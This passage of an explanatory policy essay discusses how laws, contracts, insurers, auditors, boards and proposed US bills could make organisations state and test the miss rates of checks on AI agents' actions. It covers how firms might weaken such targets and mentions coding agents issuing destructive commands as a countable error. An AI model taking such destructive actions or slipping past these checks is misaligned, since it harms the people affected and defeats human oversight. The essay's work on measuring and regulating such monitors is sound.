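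Such a rule could also produce token tests. A company might try its classifier on 20 easy cases, see no misses and file the result. Even if the cases were realistic, 20 without a miss would show only that the miss rate was probably below 14%. A five-person business also cannot afford the tests that a bank can, so a court would have to consider the size of the organisation and how much harm a miss could cause.

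### Customers, insurers, auditors and boards

A customer can require a supplier to state an error rate without waiting for a law. The customer-service firm could buy its filter under a contract that lets it submit 400 fresh bad drafts of its own choosing every quarter and pay less if the filter catches too few. If the supplier promises a 90% catch rate, a pass mark of 87% would allow for bad luck. A small firm may be unable to get such terms from a large AI developer, but a government or a bank probably could. The people hurt by the errors may not be party to the contract, so the firm might accept a cheaper, worse filter.

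Insurers have a financial interest in the number. In the earlier costing example, agents attempted one $1 million error a day. A check that misses 11% of these would cost an insurer about $40 million a year, compared with about $7 million for a check that misses 2%. An insurer that covered such losses would want to see the test results before setting a price, and a company that lied about them could lose its cover. But insurers can set prices this way only for losses that happen often enough to measure. For a rare catastrophe, they may simply refuse cover or cap what they pay, and the cap gives the company no reason to prevent damage above it.

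Auditors can check a number that a company has already stated. The EU's rules for auditing large platforms, which Eurlexa reproduces, count an omission or error in reported data as a misstatement, whether intentional or not. An auditor could object if a platform reported a 5% miss rate when its records showed 17%. But if the law does not require a company to state a limit, leaving it out is not a misstatement. The company also usually pays the auditor. The Nimrod case shows how little an outside reviewer achieves without examining the evidence.

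A company's board can require managers to state the number. Directors have a personal reason to do so, because shareholders can sue them for failing to monitor a risk that is central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed such a lawsuit against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety to proceed. The board of the hypothetical company could ask for a one-page quarterly list of every reduced check, with its limit and latest measured rate. But directors answer to shareholders, who may be happy to save $111,000 a day if most of the harm falls on others.

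### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give a federal regulator power over frontier models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

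A regulator that can block a model must decide how much risk is too much, even if the law sets no figure. It could publish numerical guidance, as the NRC does for reactors, or decide each case without stating its limit. Requiring approval before release would give the regulator the most influence, because a developer that refused to provide a miss rate could not release its model.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could help or hinder measurement. If a developer has to pay for harm regardless of what it knew, measuring the risk does not increase the compensation it owes and may help it prevent the harm. But if juries can also award punitive damages, the developer still has the Pinto problem, and its lawyers may advise against writing down an accepted error rate.

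### Preventing boilerplate and flattering numbers

Any such mandate could produce uninformative paperwork, and experience in Europe partly supports this worry. The code of practice has led developers to promise "safety margins" without giving their size, and the Digital Services Act has led platforms to publish precise percentages that nobody can compare. Yet the platforms' figures are more useful than words would have been. Anyone can work out that the three numbers Snapchat published are inconsistent, and researchers can ask what YouTube's published miss rate of 99.85% means.

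Agarwal and colleagues discuss several ways an organisation could weaken a mandatory target, such as choosing a limit so generous that it is never exceeded. They would require the organisation to publish the target it uses internally and to explain any change. Publishing the measured rate beside the limit would also help, since readers would wonder why a company whose classifier misses 11% wanted permission to miss 60%.

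An organisation could also keep the target but exempt its hardest cases, as in the earlier classifier example. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that it fix what the target covers and publish this with the target. Setting separate targets for every product, country and language would take a lot of work, so they suggest requiring them only for categories with enough cases to test, and publishing the share of categories that have one.

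Regulators also have to decide whether to prescribe the test. A single official test would make companies' results comparable, but developers would tune their systems to it, and its flaws would affect every company's results. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to let companies choose a method and disclose it, but the first platform reports show the drawbacks of that freedom. Regulators could compromise by prescribing the definitions and letting companies choose the cases. Every company would then count dangerous actions that skipped the check as misses, and report how many cases it tested and how it found them.

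A legislature could begin with large organisations that replace human checks on common, countable errors, such as wrongly refused benefits or destructive commands by coding agents. An inspector could repeat a test for such errors in a few days.
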